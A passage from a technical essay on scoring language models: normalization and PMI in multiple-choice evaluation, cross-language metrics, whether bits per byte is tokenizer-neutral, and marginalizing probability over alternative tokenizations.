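The second term usually comes from a neutral prompt such as "Answer:" and takes an extra run of the model. A long answer tends to have a lower probability in both terms, so much of the length effect cancels, along with any general preference for common strings. Both terms score whole strings, so A and B still give the same PMI if their probabilities also match after the neutral prompt. But PMI favours answers that are improbable after that prompt. Suppose both models give " Sydney" a probability of 0.02 after "Answer:", " Canberra" 0.004 and " Canning" 0.0005. If the question makes " Sydney" 17.5 times as likely, " Canberra" 75 times and " Canning" 160 times, " Canning" gets the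 highest PMI despite being the least probable of the three.

GPT-3's developers used this score on three benchmarks, ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE. EleutherAI notes that the only reason they gave for choosing those three was that the score improved performance. That is a weak reason when the aim is to compare models, since a developer who picks the best-performing score for each task can gain points that a competitor with a fixed rule doesn't get.

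Scoring option letters removes the effect of length, because " A" and " D" are equally long, so `acc` and `acc_norm` must agree. However, it also requires the model to handle the lettered format. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, when the harness scored the answer texts, and 26.5% when it scored the letters, which is close to chance with four options.

*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such decisions can change a ranking of models. It compares six Norwegian models of two billion parameters that differ only in their training data. One setup scored the answer texts without normalization and reported accuracy. The other scored option letters, normalized by character count, and reported the probability of the right answer. The setups also rescaled and averaged the task scores differently.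 Their rankings were largely reversed (Kendall's τ = −0.6), and the training corpus that came first under one setup came last under the other.

Normalization probably contributed little to that reversal, since the strings compared in the second setup have equal length. The result is better evidence about the combined effect of the setup choices than about normalization alone. Qian and colleagues also point out that a normalized score is no longer a true probability, and that with PMI the score can exceed 1, as the factors of 75 and 160 above do.

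### Comparing languages

Bytes and characters are shared units only as long as the text is the same. A translation has different bytes. In UTF-8, a Russian letter takes two bytes and a common Chinese character takes three. Suppose a model gives the name of Australia's capital a probability of 0.30, or 1.74 bits, after the same question in three languages:

| Answer | Characters | Bytes | Bits per character | Bits per byte |
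|---|---|---|---|---|
| " Canberra" | 9 | 9 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| " Канберра" | 9 | 17 | 0.193 | 0.102 |
| "堪培拉" | 3 | 9 | 0.579 | 0.193 |

The model seems to predict the Russian answer almost twice as well as the others when the score is divided by bytes, and the Chinese answer three times worse when it is divided by characters. These differences come entirely from the writing systems and the UTF-8 encoding. Word perplexity doesn't help with Chinese, which is written without spaces between words.

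Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026), in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, tested how six metrics behave when the content is held constant. They trained small Llama 3-style models on two collections of parallel translations, EuroParl (21 languages) and the United Nations Parallel Corpus (six languages). For each collection, they trained one model per language (about 143 million parameters and 32,000 vocabulary entries) and one model for all languages together (about 279 million parameters and 150,000 vocabulary entries). They then scored the models on FLORES-200, a set of about 2,000 sentences translated into many languages.

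Three of the metrics were per-token loss, perplexity and bits per character. Two more are meant to adjust for differences in length between languages. Bits per English character divides the translation's total loss, in bits, by the number of characters in the English original, which would give 0.193 for all three answers above. Information parity divides the total loss of the English text by that of the translation. The sixth, mean reciprocal rank, averages 1/rank of the correct token instead of using its probability.

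For the United Nations models, which languages stood out depended on the metric. Chinese was a clear outlier in bits per character, probably because it uses far fewer characters for the same content. That gap shrank with bits per English character and information parity, and French became the outlier, although its per-token loss was lower than English's. Poelman and de Lhoneux attribute this to the length of the French translations. The product of bits per English character and information parity is the English model's bits per character, which is the same for every language. One is therefore always high where the other is low, so their agreement on French isn't independent confirmation.

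The study did not include bits per byte. Bulgarian and Greek are the only EuroParl languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, and neither stood out on the six metrics. Dividing by bytes would have nearly doubled the denominator for both, making them look far easier to predict.

Even a perfect unit would leave a second problem in comparing languages, because a sentence has more than one translation and a model gives each a different probability. To measure this, Poelman and de Lhoneux used about 2,000 English news sentences, each with two independent German translations and a heavy paraphrase of each translation. They called a sentence inconsistent if its English score fell between the German scores, so the choice of translation decides which language looks easier. Between 47% and 52% of sentences were inconsistent, depending on the metric and the model.

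If language made no difference and the five scores for a sentence were in random order, the English score would fall between the highest and lowest German scores 60% of the time. The observed rates are not far below that, so for a single sentence, the wording affects the score about as much as the language does.

Averages over the whole set are steadier. With the single-language models, all four original German versions scored between 2.09 and 2.20 bits per character, below the 2.27 for English. Poelman and de Lhoneux could reverse the result only by re-sorting the translations, putting the easiest version of every sentence in one set and the hardest in another. The easier set scored 1.82 and the harder one 2.44, above English. No ordinary test set would be that lopsided, so the reversal is a worst case. But a test of individual facts doesn't average over many sentences, so an experimenter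 who asks one model in English and another in Chinese can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from knowledge or phrasing.

Poelman and de Lhoneux conclude that comparing languages requires assumptions that a parallel test set doesn't supply, such as that all human languages share a statistical distribution.

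## Is bits per byte neutral between tokenizers?

Many researchers conclude that the tokenizer doesn't affect bits per byte (BPB), because a text has the same number of bytes whichever model reads it. Schaeffer and Koyejo collect examples of this claim. Andrej Karpathy describes BPB in his *autoresearch* code as a "vocab size-independent evaluation metric", and the 2020 paper on The Pile, a training dataset, preferred BPB for its "invariance to different tokenization schemes".

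*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a newer example, presents a corpus of Polish written before 1918 and language models trained on it. One model, with 349 million parameters, has a loss of 2.6726 nats per token. The test text has 189,138,427 bytes and 56,363,707 tokens, so one nat per token equals 0.4299 bits per byte (BPB), and the loss comes to 1.149 BPB. *Wieszcz-XIX* adds that "no vocabulary can move" a BPB score.

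The claim that bits per byte (BPB) is neutral between tokenizers can mean two things. The first is that models which give a text the same probability get the same BPB. This is Mielke's rule, and it is true by arithmetic. The second is that the choice of tokenizer gives no model an advantage, which Schaeffer and Koyejo tested on untrained models.

### The score of an untrained model

A uniform model pays log₂ V bits for every token, whatever the text. For a text of N tokens and B bytes,

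BPB = (N / B) × log₂ V = tokens per byte × bits per token

If a model has learned nothing and gives every token equal probability, its BPB is the number of tokens per byte times the number of bits per token. If BPB favoured no tokenizer, this product would be the same for all such models. A larger vocabulary lowers the number of tokens per byte, because each token covers more text, but raises the number of bits per token, because more tokens share the probability. These changes don't necessarily cancel, so the product can differ between tokenizers.

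The Polish corpus gives a quick check. Its developers trained tokenizers of four sizes by the same procedure and measured how many bytes each token covered on average. The last two columns follow from the formula:

| Vocabulary | Bytes per token | Bits per token, uniform model | BPB, uniform model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 3.079 | 11.97 | 3.89 |
| 8,000 | 3.342 | 12.97 | 3.88 |
| 16,000 | 3.847 | 13.97 | 3.63 |
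| 32,000 | 4.208 | 14.97 | 3.56 |

So a vocabulary can move BPB. Going from 8,000 tokens to 32,000 lowers the untrained score by 0.32.

Byte-pair encoding learns from data. The toy vocabulary learned from the training text "papa" has 258 entries. A uniform model over it gives "papa" a probability of 1/258, which is 8.01 bits, or 2.00 bits per byte. The word "pipe" has no "pa" in it, so it takes four tokens and comes to 8.01 bits per byte. With a vocabulary of the 256 single bytes, both words would come to exactly 8 bits per byte. The model is uniform in both cases, so the difference comes from the merges, which record that "papa" was common. Schaeffer and Koyejo describe this as the tokenizer-model pair having learned something, even though the model has not.

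They contrast this with a tokenizer that learns nothing from data and cuts every text into blocks of k bytes. Its vocabulary has 256^k entries, so an untrained model that gives every entry equal probability uses 8k bits per token. There are 1/k tokens per byte, which gives 8 bits per byte for every k, provided that k divides the length of each document. Two-byte blocks require a vocabulary of 65,536 entries and three-byte blocks require almost 17 million, yet both score the same as single bytes. A large vocabulary gives an untrained model an advantage only if its entries match strings common in the test text.

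Real networks don't start out exactly uniform, because their initial weights are random. If the logits have variance s², the expected loss is about log V + s²/2 nats per token. In Schaeffer and Koyejo's example of a network 4,096 units wide, initialized by a current method, the s²/2 term is 0.0045 bits per token, compared with 15 bits for a uniform model with 32,768 tokens. The uniform model therefore approximates such networks well at initialization.

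### Where the minimum lies

Each doubling of the vocabulary adds one bit per token. Going from 256 entries to 512 raises the number of bits per token from 8 to 9, so BPB falls only if the number of tokens drops by more than a ninth. Going from 524,288 to 1,048,576 raises it from 19 to 20, so a drop of more than a twentieth is enough. The required drop shrinks as the vocabulary grows, but later merges also save fewer tokens, because early merges join letters that occur together very often, while late ones add rare words. BPB reaches its minimum when another merge no longer saves enough tokens to offset the increase in bits per token.

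Option letters are the extreme case because they become single tokens at a small vocabulary size and can't get any shorter. From 413 entries on, each label from " A" to " D" is one two-byte token, so BPB is half of log₂ V. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects, BPB rises from 4.34 at 413 entries to 10.00 at about a million, while accuracy is 22.95% at every size. A uniform model never gives the first letter a lower probability than the others, and the scoring program breaks ties in favour of the first option, so accuracy is the share of questions whose right answer comes first.

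For ordinary text, Schaeffer and Koyejo trained byte-pair tokenizers on 10 GB of English web pages and measured them on another 1.04 GB. They learned a single list of merges up to 1,048,576 entries and cut it back to get every smaller vocabulary, the same shortcut that the Trinity developers used. This gave them an exact token count at every size from 256 upward, with no interpolation. They then repeated the procedure on program code and four other languages:

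| Corpus | Vocabulary with the lowest BPB | Lowest BPB | BPB at the largest vocabulary tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 24,114 | 3.24 | 3.93 |
| Code | 8,271 | 4.25 | 5.37 |
| French | 26,977 | 3.32 | 3.97 |
| Hindi | 504 | 2.58 | 4.52 |
| Russian | 117,360 | 1.83 | 1.96 |
| Chinese | no minimum found | 3.21 | 3.21 |

(The largest vocabulary was 262,144 for Hindi and 1,048,576 for the rest.)

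In English, the score falls from 8 BPB with single bytes to 3.24 and then rises again. Between the minimum and the end of the sweep, the average token grows from about 4.5 bytes to 5.1, which cuts the number of tokens by 12%, but the average number of bits per token rises by 37%, from 14.6 to 20.

The position of the minimum depends heavily on how the tokenizer treats the writing system. As the vocabulary grows from 504 entries to 262,144, the average Hindi token grows only from 3.5 bytes to 4.0, and a single Hindi letter takes three bytes. A likely cause is that Schaeffer and Koyejo adopted GPT-2's rule against merging different kinds of characters. The rule doesn't count Hindi vowel signs as letters, so it breaks most words into short pieces that can't merge. Chinese, by contrast, has no spaces to stop merges, so they can keep building longer phrases, and the score was still level at the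 end of the sweep.

Changing the tokenization algorithm also changes the score. SuperBPE, a variant of byte-pair encoding (BPE), starts to merge across word boundaries once the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. When that size is 262,144 entries, the English minimum moves to about 34 million, which Schaeffer and Koyejo present as a stress test of BPB, not as advice. For a more practical comparison, they took two tokenizers that SuperBPE's developers had released, one BPE and one SuperBPE, each with 200,000 tokens. Untrained models with these tokenizers differ by 0.88 BPB on English. Each token contributes 17.6 bits in both models because the vocabularies are the same size, so the whole difference comes from SuperBPE using about 50 fewer tokens per 1,000 bytes.

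Training can shrink or reverse these gaps, so they can't be subtracted from trained models' scores as corrections. In *Breaking the Token Ceiling*, Marathe, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with equally large networks on Llama 3's tokens and on bytes. With their figure of 4.5 bytes per token, a uniform model over Llama 3's vocabulary scores 3.77 BPB. That is more than 4 BPB lower than the 8.02 of a uniform model over their byte vocabulary, which includes four special symbols. After each model was trained with about 1.8 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, the byte model had the lower BPB. Their fitted curves level off at 0.897 BPB for bytes and 0.957 for tokens.

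The byte model also did almost five times as much computation for the same amount of text, so this result can't isolate the effect of the tokenizer. It does show that a model's score before training is a poor guide to its score after training. There is also evidence that the vocabulary matters after training. Schaeffer and Koyejo cite Delétang and colleagues (2024), who found that the compression their transformers achieved changed with the vocabulary, though they had expected shorter sequences and larger vocabularies to offset each other.

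### The tokenizer trilemma

Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no score, including one designed to avoid this problem, can have all three of the properties below. They use "predictions" to mean the probabilities that a model and its tokenizer together give to every possible text.

1. Only the truth scores best. For a given tokenizer, predictions that match the true distribution of texts get a better expected score than any other predictions.
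2. Same predictions, same score. Two models that give every text the same probability get the same score, however their tokenizers split it.
3. Untrained models tie. Models that have learned nothing get the same score under every tokenizer, whatever the texts are.

A tiny language is enough to follow the proof. Suppose that it has two letters, a and b, and that every text is two letters long. Tokenizer 1 has the tokens "a" and "b", and tokenizer 2 also has "aa". Under tokenizer 2, a uniform model gives "aa" a probability of 1/3 and each of the other texts 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Rescaling these so that the four texts add up to 1 gives the last column:

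| Text | Untrained model 1 | Untrained model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| ab | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| ba | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| bb | 1/4 | 1/6 |

The proof then takes four steps.

1. Suppose that the true distribution of texts is the one model 1 predicts, with all four equally common.
2. Build a copy of model 2's predictions on tokenizer 1. The copy starts with "a" with probability 2/3 and follows it with another "a" with probability 3/4, which gives "aa" 1/2. After a "b", either letter has probability 1/2. The other three texts then get 1/6 each.
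3. By the first property, model 1 must score better than the copy. Measured in bits, model 1 needs 2.00 per text on average and the copy needs 2.19.
4. By the second property, the copy must score the same as model 2. So model 1 scores better than model 2, and the two untrained models don't tie.

These steps don't depend on how the score works, so they rule out every possible score. They assume that the tokenizer is lossless, meaning that the original text can always be recovered from the tokens, and that some model can represent the copied predictions. The chain rule guarantees that such a model exists if its size is unlimited, but a network of fixed size might not be able to represent them.

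If the texts had followed model 2's predictions instead, model 2 would have needed 1.79 bits and model 1 2.00 bits. Each tokenizer does better on text that resembles what its vocabulary was built for, and neither is better in general.

Any score therefore has to give up at least one property:

| Score | Only the truth scores best | Same predictions, same score | Untrained models tie |
|---|---|---|---|
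| Per-token loss | yes | no | no |
| Bits per byte | yes | yes | no |
| Bits per byte minus the untrained model's bits per byte | yes | no | yes |

How much this counts against BPB depends on whether untrained models should get the same score. The two in the example make different predictions, so an experimenter who wants to know which system predicts "aa" better has no reason to call them equal. The third property is attractive when the goal is instead to measure how much the network itself learned.

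Subtracting the untrained score serves that purpose, but it favors models with worse untrained scores. With the limits Marathe and colleagues estimated, the model on Llama 3's tokens would improve by 2.81 BPB over its untrained score and the byte model by 7.13. Most of that difference comes from the starting points, since the final scores are only 0.06 apart.

### The unigram-normalized loss

The best-known alternative to BPB uses a different starting point. A unigram model ignores context and gives each token its overall frequency in the corpus. Roh, Oh and Lee (2020), in *Unigram-Normalized Perplexity as a Language Model Performance Measure with Different Vocabulary Sizes*, proposed dividing each token's probability by that frequency. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary*, turned the result into a loss:

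Lᵤ = −(1/N) × the sum, over all tokens, of log [p(token | earlier tokens) / u(token)]

Here u(token) is the token's frequency. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so Lᵤ is the model's per-token loss minus the unigram model's. A model that predicts from token frequencies alone scores 0, and one that makes good use of context scores below 0.

The correction is useful because ordinary perplexity gives a model a good score for predicting frequent tokens in text that contains little else. In Roh and colleagues' test set, a sentence made up almost entirely of placeholders for numbers had the second-best perplexity before the correction and ranked 166th after it.

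Roh and colleagues also argue that the measure is independent of vocabulary size. Their proof replaces each occurrence of one word with one of two new vocabulary entries, chosen at random. If " Canberra" became the first entry with probability β, that entry's probability in context and its frequency would both be β times those of " Canberra", so their ratio would stay the same. The proof covers vocabularies that grow in this way, with every word still a single token, but not a tokenizer that splits " Canberra" into " Can" and "berra", which changes the number of tokens. The experiment has the same limit, since Roh and colleagues varied the vocabulary only by dropping rare words.

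Models A and B give identical probabilities to the five Australian cities but can get different scores. Suppose the corpus consists only of their answers, each city appears as often as the models predict, and only the answers' tokens count. In A, every city is one token whose frequency equals its probability, so A scores 0. B averages 1.5 tokens per answer, and a unigram model over those tokens would need 3.50 bits per answer. B itself needs 2.12 bits, the same as A and 1.38 fewer than the unigram model. Spread over 1.5 tokens, that difference gives B a score of −0.92 bits per token.

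B predicts "berra" more accurately after " Can" than a model without access to " Can" does. This alone makes B seem to have learned something about context that A has not. A never makes that prediction, because its tokenizer encodes " Canberra" as a single token.

Schaeffer and Koyejo rewrite the loss in a form that explains the failure:

Lᵤ = bytes per token × (BPB of the model − BPB of the unigram model)

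The tokenizer affects all three quantities on the right. The first brings back the division by token count that led researchers to abandon per-token loss. In the trilemma, Lᵤ is one of the scores that subtract a starting point. It gives unigram models a score of 0, but it can give different scores to models that make the same predictions.

Tao and colleagues call the loss "vocabulary-insensitive", citing its correlation of 0.989 with bits per character across their models. The models range from 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters outside the vocabulary, and larger models do better on both measures, so pooling the sizes would produce a high correlation even if the two measures gave conflicting results for every choice of vocabulary.

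To check, Schaeffer and Koyejo read the 56 points off the published figure and matched each one to its model size. Among models of the same size but different vocabularies, the correlation ranges from −0.61 to +0.48, depending on the size. After they subtracted each size's average from both measures, the overall correlation fell to 0.057. Errors in reading the figure can't account for this, because randomly shifting the points by up to one pixel kept the correlation between 0.046 and 0.067.

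The disagreement affects which vocabulary size a developer would choose. On the same models, Lᵤ is lowest at vocabularies between 10,240 and 48,128 entries, depending on the model's size, while bits per character is lowest at 96,256 entries for every model size. That was the largest vocabulary Tao and colleagues trained, so the optimum for bits per character may be larger. They used Lᵤ to argue that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 should have had a vocabulary of at least 216,000 tokens instead of 32,000.

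One of their own checks on this method is weak. They trained two models with the same compute, one with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and one with the 35,000 that their formula recommended. The second was 0.6 percentage points more accurate on average over seven benchmarks. Schaeffer and Koyejo point out that the formula predicts a difference of only 0.000045 nats per token between the two, and that each vocabulary was tested with only one model. They also found a units error in the released code. Correcting it lowers the recommended vocabulary to about 20,000, although sizes from 10,000 to 64,000 fit the data almost equally well.

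### The dispute over the use of bits per byte

A compression program that uses a model's probabilities can store a text in almost exactly −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model assigns to the text, so a lower BPB means a smaller file. This is true whether the saving comes from a good vocabulary or a good network. Schaeffer and Koyejo accept this, and write that BPB is a good measure of how many bits a tokenizer and model together need to encode a text, but they object to using it to answer other questions.

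Tomasz Limisiewicz, a tokenization researcher whose work Schaeffer and Koyejo criticize, replied in a thread on X on 8 October 2026. By their account, he argues that BPB should be measured on held-out text from the training mixture, where it gives an early if imperfect indication of how well a model will perform, even when comparing models with different tokenizers. This defends BPB as a practical indicator and doesn't require untrained models to have the same BPB. Schaeffer and Koyejo answer that, across one set of trained models, the choice of text can even reverse the relation between BPB and task scores.

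Limisiewicz is also an author of *Breaking the Token Ceiling*, which is less favourable to BPB. Marathe and colleagues write that BPB "does not allow fair comparison" between models with different training objectives and tokenization schemes. They based this on a comparison at about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, in which four byte-level models all had a lower BPB than a token model trained on ordinary text but did worse on multiple-choice questions, text generation and translation.

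The advantage that tokenizers give untrained models can't explain this result, because it favoured the token model. Marathe and colleagues suspect the cause is how the models used their compute. With the same total compute, a byte model does more computation per unit of text, so it processes less text than a token model. The researchers criticize BPB for failing to predict task performance, but it could still accurately measure how well each system encodes text.

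Before this dispute, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) made a more cautious recommendation in their paper on the Paloma benchmark. They write that dividing by bytes only "partially addresses" differences in vocabulary, because the vocabulary determines which sequences a model can assign probability to. They therefore prefer a shared vocabulary, and they ask researchers to report any factor that an experiment leaves uncontrolled.

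*Wieszcz-XIX* reports scores of 1.333, 1.249 and 1.149 BPB for its models with 47, 107 and 349 million parameters. These models share one tokenizer, so vocabulary does not explain the differences between their scores. The paper also compares them with two modern Polish models that have other tokenizers. This comparison shows which system encodes the old texts in fewer bits, but the differences in score combine the effects of the network, its training data and its vocabulary.

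## Does the usual score miss probability on other tokenizations?

Bits per byte, `acc` and the other whole-string scores start from the canonical probability. A model can also produce the same string through other token sequences, and the marginal probability is the sum over all of the string's token sequences, including the canonical one. Every term in that sum is positive, so the canonical probability is a lower bound on the marginal probability.

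Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, give the example of a vocabulary with six tokens, {a, ab, b, c, ca, cab}, which can spell "cab" in four ways. Suppose that the tokenizer produces the single token "cab" and that a model gives these probabilities:

| Tokenization | Next-token probabilities | Product |
|---|---|---|
| cab | 0.20 | 0.200 |
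| ca + b | 0.04 × 0.25 | 0.010 |
| c + ab | 0.05 × 0.10 | 0.005 |
| c + a + b | 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.50 | 0.005 |
| Sum | | 0.220 |

The canonical probability is 0.20, or 2.32 bits, but the model writes "cab" in 22% of samples, which is 2.18 bits. (In real vocabularies, some tokens also run past the end of the string, a complication that belongs to the conversion into byte probabilities.)

Missing the 0.02 would not distort comparisons if every model missed the same share. But suppose a second model gives the token "cab" a probability of 0.22 and the other three sequences almost nothing. Both models give the text "cab" a total probability of about 0.22, yet the second model's canonical score is better by 0.14 bits. So bits per byte gives the same score to models with the same predictions only if it uses the marginal probability. With the canonical probability, their scores are only approximately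 equal.

### Why the exact sum is hard to compute

For a short answer, a program can add up the probabilities of all the tokenizations. A string of n bytes has at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ tokenizations, and many of the possible pieces won't be in the vocabulary. That limit is 256 for " Canberra" but about 268 million for the 29 bytes of " Australian Capital Territory".

In a simpler model, where each token's probability depends only on the token before it, a program can add up the probabilities of all tokenizations without listing them separately. It moves through the string from left to right and combines all tokenizations that have reached the same point with the same last token. A language model's next-token probabilities depend on all the earlier tokens, so the program can't combine tokenizations this way.

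Geh and colleagues prove that deciding whether any tokenization of a string has a probability above a given threshold is NP-complete. A fast general method is therefore unlikely to exist, because it would also solve a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Computing the marginal probability exactly is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a problem in that family.

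The proof turns a logic puzzle into a string such as "abcabcdd", with the vocabulary {a, ab, bc, c, d}. Each "abc" can be split into "a" + "bc" or "ab" + "c", and the choice stands for setting one variable to true or false. Each "d" stands for a condition on the variables, and the model is built to give "d" a high probability only if the earlier choices meet that condition. Anyone who can find the most likely tokenization can therefore tell whether the puzzle has a solution. With a variant of the model, anyone who can sum the probabilities of all tokenizations can tell how many solutions there are.

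The proof covers the worst case and assumes that a language model can represent any set of next-token probabilities. Real models learn from ordinary text, so there is no reason to expect their tokenizations to encode logic puzzles, and an approximation can still work well.

### Importance sampling

The usual approximation draws tokenizations at random and corrects for how likely each one was to come up. Let P(T) be the model's probability for a tokenization T of the string S, and let Q(T | S) be the probability of drawing T. The procedure for drawing is called the proposal. Then

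p(S) = the average of P(T) / Q(T | S), over tokenizations T drawn from Q

This holds for any proposal that can produce every tokenization with positive probability under the model. A good proposal draws each tokenization about as often as the model would when generating the string, so the ratios vary little and a few draws are enough.

Chirkova and colleagues designed a proposal that works with any tokenizer:

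1. Split the text at spaces and line breaks into blocks, which are roughly words, and cut up the very long ones.
2. List the tokenizations of the first block, keeping at most the 128 with the fewest tokens.
3. Use the model to compute the probability of each, given the tokens chosen so far.
4. Divide these probabilities by their total, draw one tokenization accordingly, and add it to the text.
5. Do the same for every other block, and multiply the drawing probabilities together to get Q.
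6. Repeat the whole procedure 30 times and average the ratios P/Q.

If "cab" is the whole text, step 4 draws the token "cab" with probability 0.20/0.22 ≈ 0.91, and the ratio is 0.20/0.91 = 0.22. The other three tokenizations also give 0.22, so one draw is enough, but it saves no computation because step 3 has already computed the full sum. With several blocks, the ratio is the product of the totals from step 4, and it varies from draw to draw because the tokens chosen for one word affect the probabilities of later words.

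Chirkova and colleagues checked the method on seven short phrases for which they could compute the exact sum. For "Did organgatuangs fly", the canonical score was 0.0240 bits per character too high and the estimate was 0.0007 too high. For one other phrase, the estimate was worse than the canonical score, but they report that this almost never happened with long texts.

The estimate can be too low if the maximum block length is too short. With a maximum of 17 characters for French, the estimated probability was lower on average than the canonical one, which is impossible for the true sum because it includes the canonical probability. Some block boundaries fell inside canonical tokens, so the procedure could never draw the canonical tokenization of those texts. The paper recommends a maximum at least as long as the longest canonical token in the text.

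### How large the gap is

Chirkova and colleagues measured the smallest GPT-2 and a version of BLOOM, a multilingual model, with 1.7 billion parameters. They used passages of up to 800 tokens and checked that the models had not trained on them. These are some of the results, in bits per character:

| Text | Model | Canonical | Estimated marginal | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, English | GPT-2 | 1.1076 | 1.1026 | 0.45% |
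| Speech transcripts, English | GPT-2 | 1.0234 | 1.0029 | 1.99% |
| Speech transcripts, English | BLOOM | 0.9022 | 0.9002 | 0.23% |
| Twitter, English | GPT-2 | 1.9610 | 1.9303 | 1.56% |
| Twitter, English | BLOOM | 1.7889 | 1.7653 | 1.32% |
| French | BLOOM | 0.8001 | 0.7993 | 0.10% |
| Urdu | BLOOM | 0.8785 | 0.8697 | 1.00% |
| Basque | BLOOM | 1.2432 | 1.2269 | 1.31% |

Most of the gaps they measured were around 0.5% or less. The larger ones came from text unlike the training data and from languages that were rare in it, such as Basque and Urdu. The speech transcripts matter most for comparing models, because the gap on this kind of text was almost nine times as large for GPT-2 as for BLOOM.

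In an earlier study, *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, Cao and Rimell (2021) reported similar percentages, but for perplexity per word. They trained English and German models on news. On other news from the same source, including the alternative tokenizations lowered the English model's perplexity only from 22.62 to 22.56. On text less like the training data, the reduction reached 0.9% for German web pages and 1.9% for English scientific abstracts.

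A gap given as a percentage of perplexity can't be compared directly with one given as a percentage of the loss. For the abstracts, perplexity fell from 179.20 to 175.87, which lowers the loss from 7.49 to 7.46 bits per word, or by 0.36%. In the table's units, Cao and Rimell's largest gap is therefore smaller than GPT-2's gap on Wikipedia.

### Rare words and names

The missing probability is spread unevenly across words, which an average over a long text doesn't show. For each word in the Wikipedia text, Chirkova and colleagues recorded the probability that their procedure would draw the canonical tokenization. It was above 0.999 for 90% of the words, including "larger" and "amphibians", and below 0.5 for 0.7%, including "temnospondyls" and "Pugong". For the names "Urabi" and "Tonnante", it was between 0.5 and 0.9.

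They attribute the pattern to how often each word appeared in training. A common word usually has a short canonical tokenization that appeared many times. A rare word takes more tokens, and the model has had fewer examples from which to learn which split the tokenizer uses.

In some cases the canonical tokenization isn't the most likely one. Geh and colleagues found that the canonical tokenization of "Hypnopaturist", "Hyp" + "nop" + "atu" + "rist", had only 0.0004 of the string's probability, while "Hyp" + "no" + "patu" + "rist" had 0.9948. Gemma's canonical tokenization of " tongueless", which has a token that spans the boundary between "tongue" and "less", had 0.474, compared with 0.518 for " tongue" + "less".

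Formatting can have the same effect. In *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the opening of a Wikipedia article about the actor Robert Boulter, as it appears in the WikiText collection. Under GPT-2, the passage's canonical tokenization held 2.7% of the probability and ranked fourth. The alternatives they list differ mostly in how they split line breaks and symbols.

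The missing cost in bits is −log₂ of the canonical share:

| String | Canonical share | Bits by which the canonical score is too high |
|---|---|---|
| "cab" (invented) | 0.909 | 0.14 |
| " tongueless" | 0.474 | 1.1 |
| Opening of the Boulter article | 0.027 | 5.2 |
| "Hypnopaturist" | 0.0004 | 11.3 |

Tests of factual knowledge often have rare names as answers, so they are more prone to this error than an average over Wikipedia text suggests. An evaluator who scores only the canonical tokenization of such a name can wrongly conclude that the model doesn't know the fact, when the model has put its probability on an unusual split of the name. For a single name, the program can usually correct this with little compute by summing the probabilities of all the tokenizations exactly.

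### Do newer models have the same gap?

The closest measurements on a 2025 model family are in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues, 2025), which tested Llama 2 and Gemma 3. The canonical tokenization still held most of the probability. Much of the rest was on sequences that differ from it only by splitting one token in two, such as "ca" + "b" for "cab". The paper doesn't report the gap in bits per character, so its results can't be added to the table for GPT-2 and BLOOM.

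Other recent experiments test how well models read text with noncanonical tokenization. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) replaced the prompt's canonical tokenization with a random one across 27 languages and six tasks. On average, Llama-3.1-8B's scores fell by 23.8% of their original value, Qwen3-8B's by 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B's by 9.9%. Scores fell more in languages whose words take more tokens.

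This ability develops during training. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) compared OLMo-2-7B's internal states for different tokenizations of the same prompt at different stages of training. The average difference shrank in every layer they report except the last, where it grew. Success on retokenized programming problems rose sharply when the developers fine-tuned the model on example responses.

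A model could process unusual tokenizations well as input and still almost never generate them, so these results don't measure the missing probability. They do make it unsafe to assume it is the same in two models, or in one model before and after fine-tuning.

### The bias of a sampled estimate

Importance sampling gives the right probability on average, but scores use the logarithm of the estimate. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average whenever the draws differ. The estimated log probability is therefore too low on average, and the estimated number of bits is too high.

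The size of this bias depends on the proposal. Geh and colleagues draw one token at a time. At each step, they remove the tokens that don't fit the string and rescale the others. For "cab", the tokens that fit at the first step are "cab" (0.20), "ca" (0.04) and "c" (0.05), which add up to 0.29. The procedure draws "cab" with probability 0.20/0.29 ≈ 0.69, and the ratio is then 0.29. The other three tokenizations have ratios between 0.04 and 0.09. The average ratio is exactly 0.22, but the average score depends on the number of draws:

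| Method | Average cost of "cab" in bits |
|---|---|
| Canonical probability | 2.32 |
| One draw | 2.48 |
| Two draws | 2.30 |
| 30 draws | 2.19 |
| Exact sum | 2.18 |

With one draw, the estimate is worse than the canonical score. The bias is roughly inversely proportional to the number of draws. Even with the same number of draws, two models can have different biases, because the ratios may vary more for one model than for the other.

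Cao and Rimell had this problem with 128 draws per document. On the German web pages, the canonical perplexity was 194.02, and the true value can't be higher than that, but their plain sampling estimate was 206.89. When they always included the canonical tokenization and sampled only the rest, the estimate fell to 192.84. Adding up the probabilities of the 128 tokenizations that the tokenizer ranked highest gave a perplexity of 192.21.

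Repeated words explain part of the difficulty. In the scientific abstracts, words that occurred more than once had an average surprisal of 9.94 nats at their first occurrence. At later occurrences, the average was 3.97 nats if the tokenization was the same and 14.93 if it was different. A random tokenization that splits the same name differently each time is therefore extremely improbable under the model. Cao and Rimell drew one tokenization per distinct word and reused it throughout the document, which lowered the German estimate from 219.63 to the 206.89 above. Only about five of the 128 tokenizations contributed much to the sum for the scientific abstracts.

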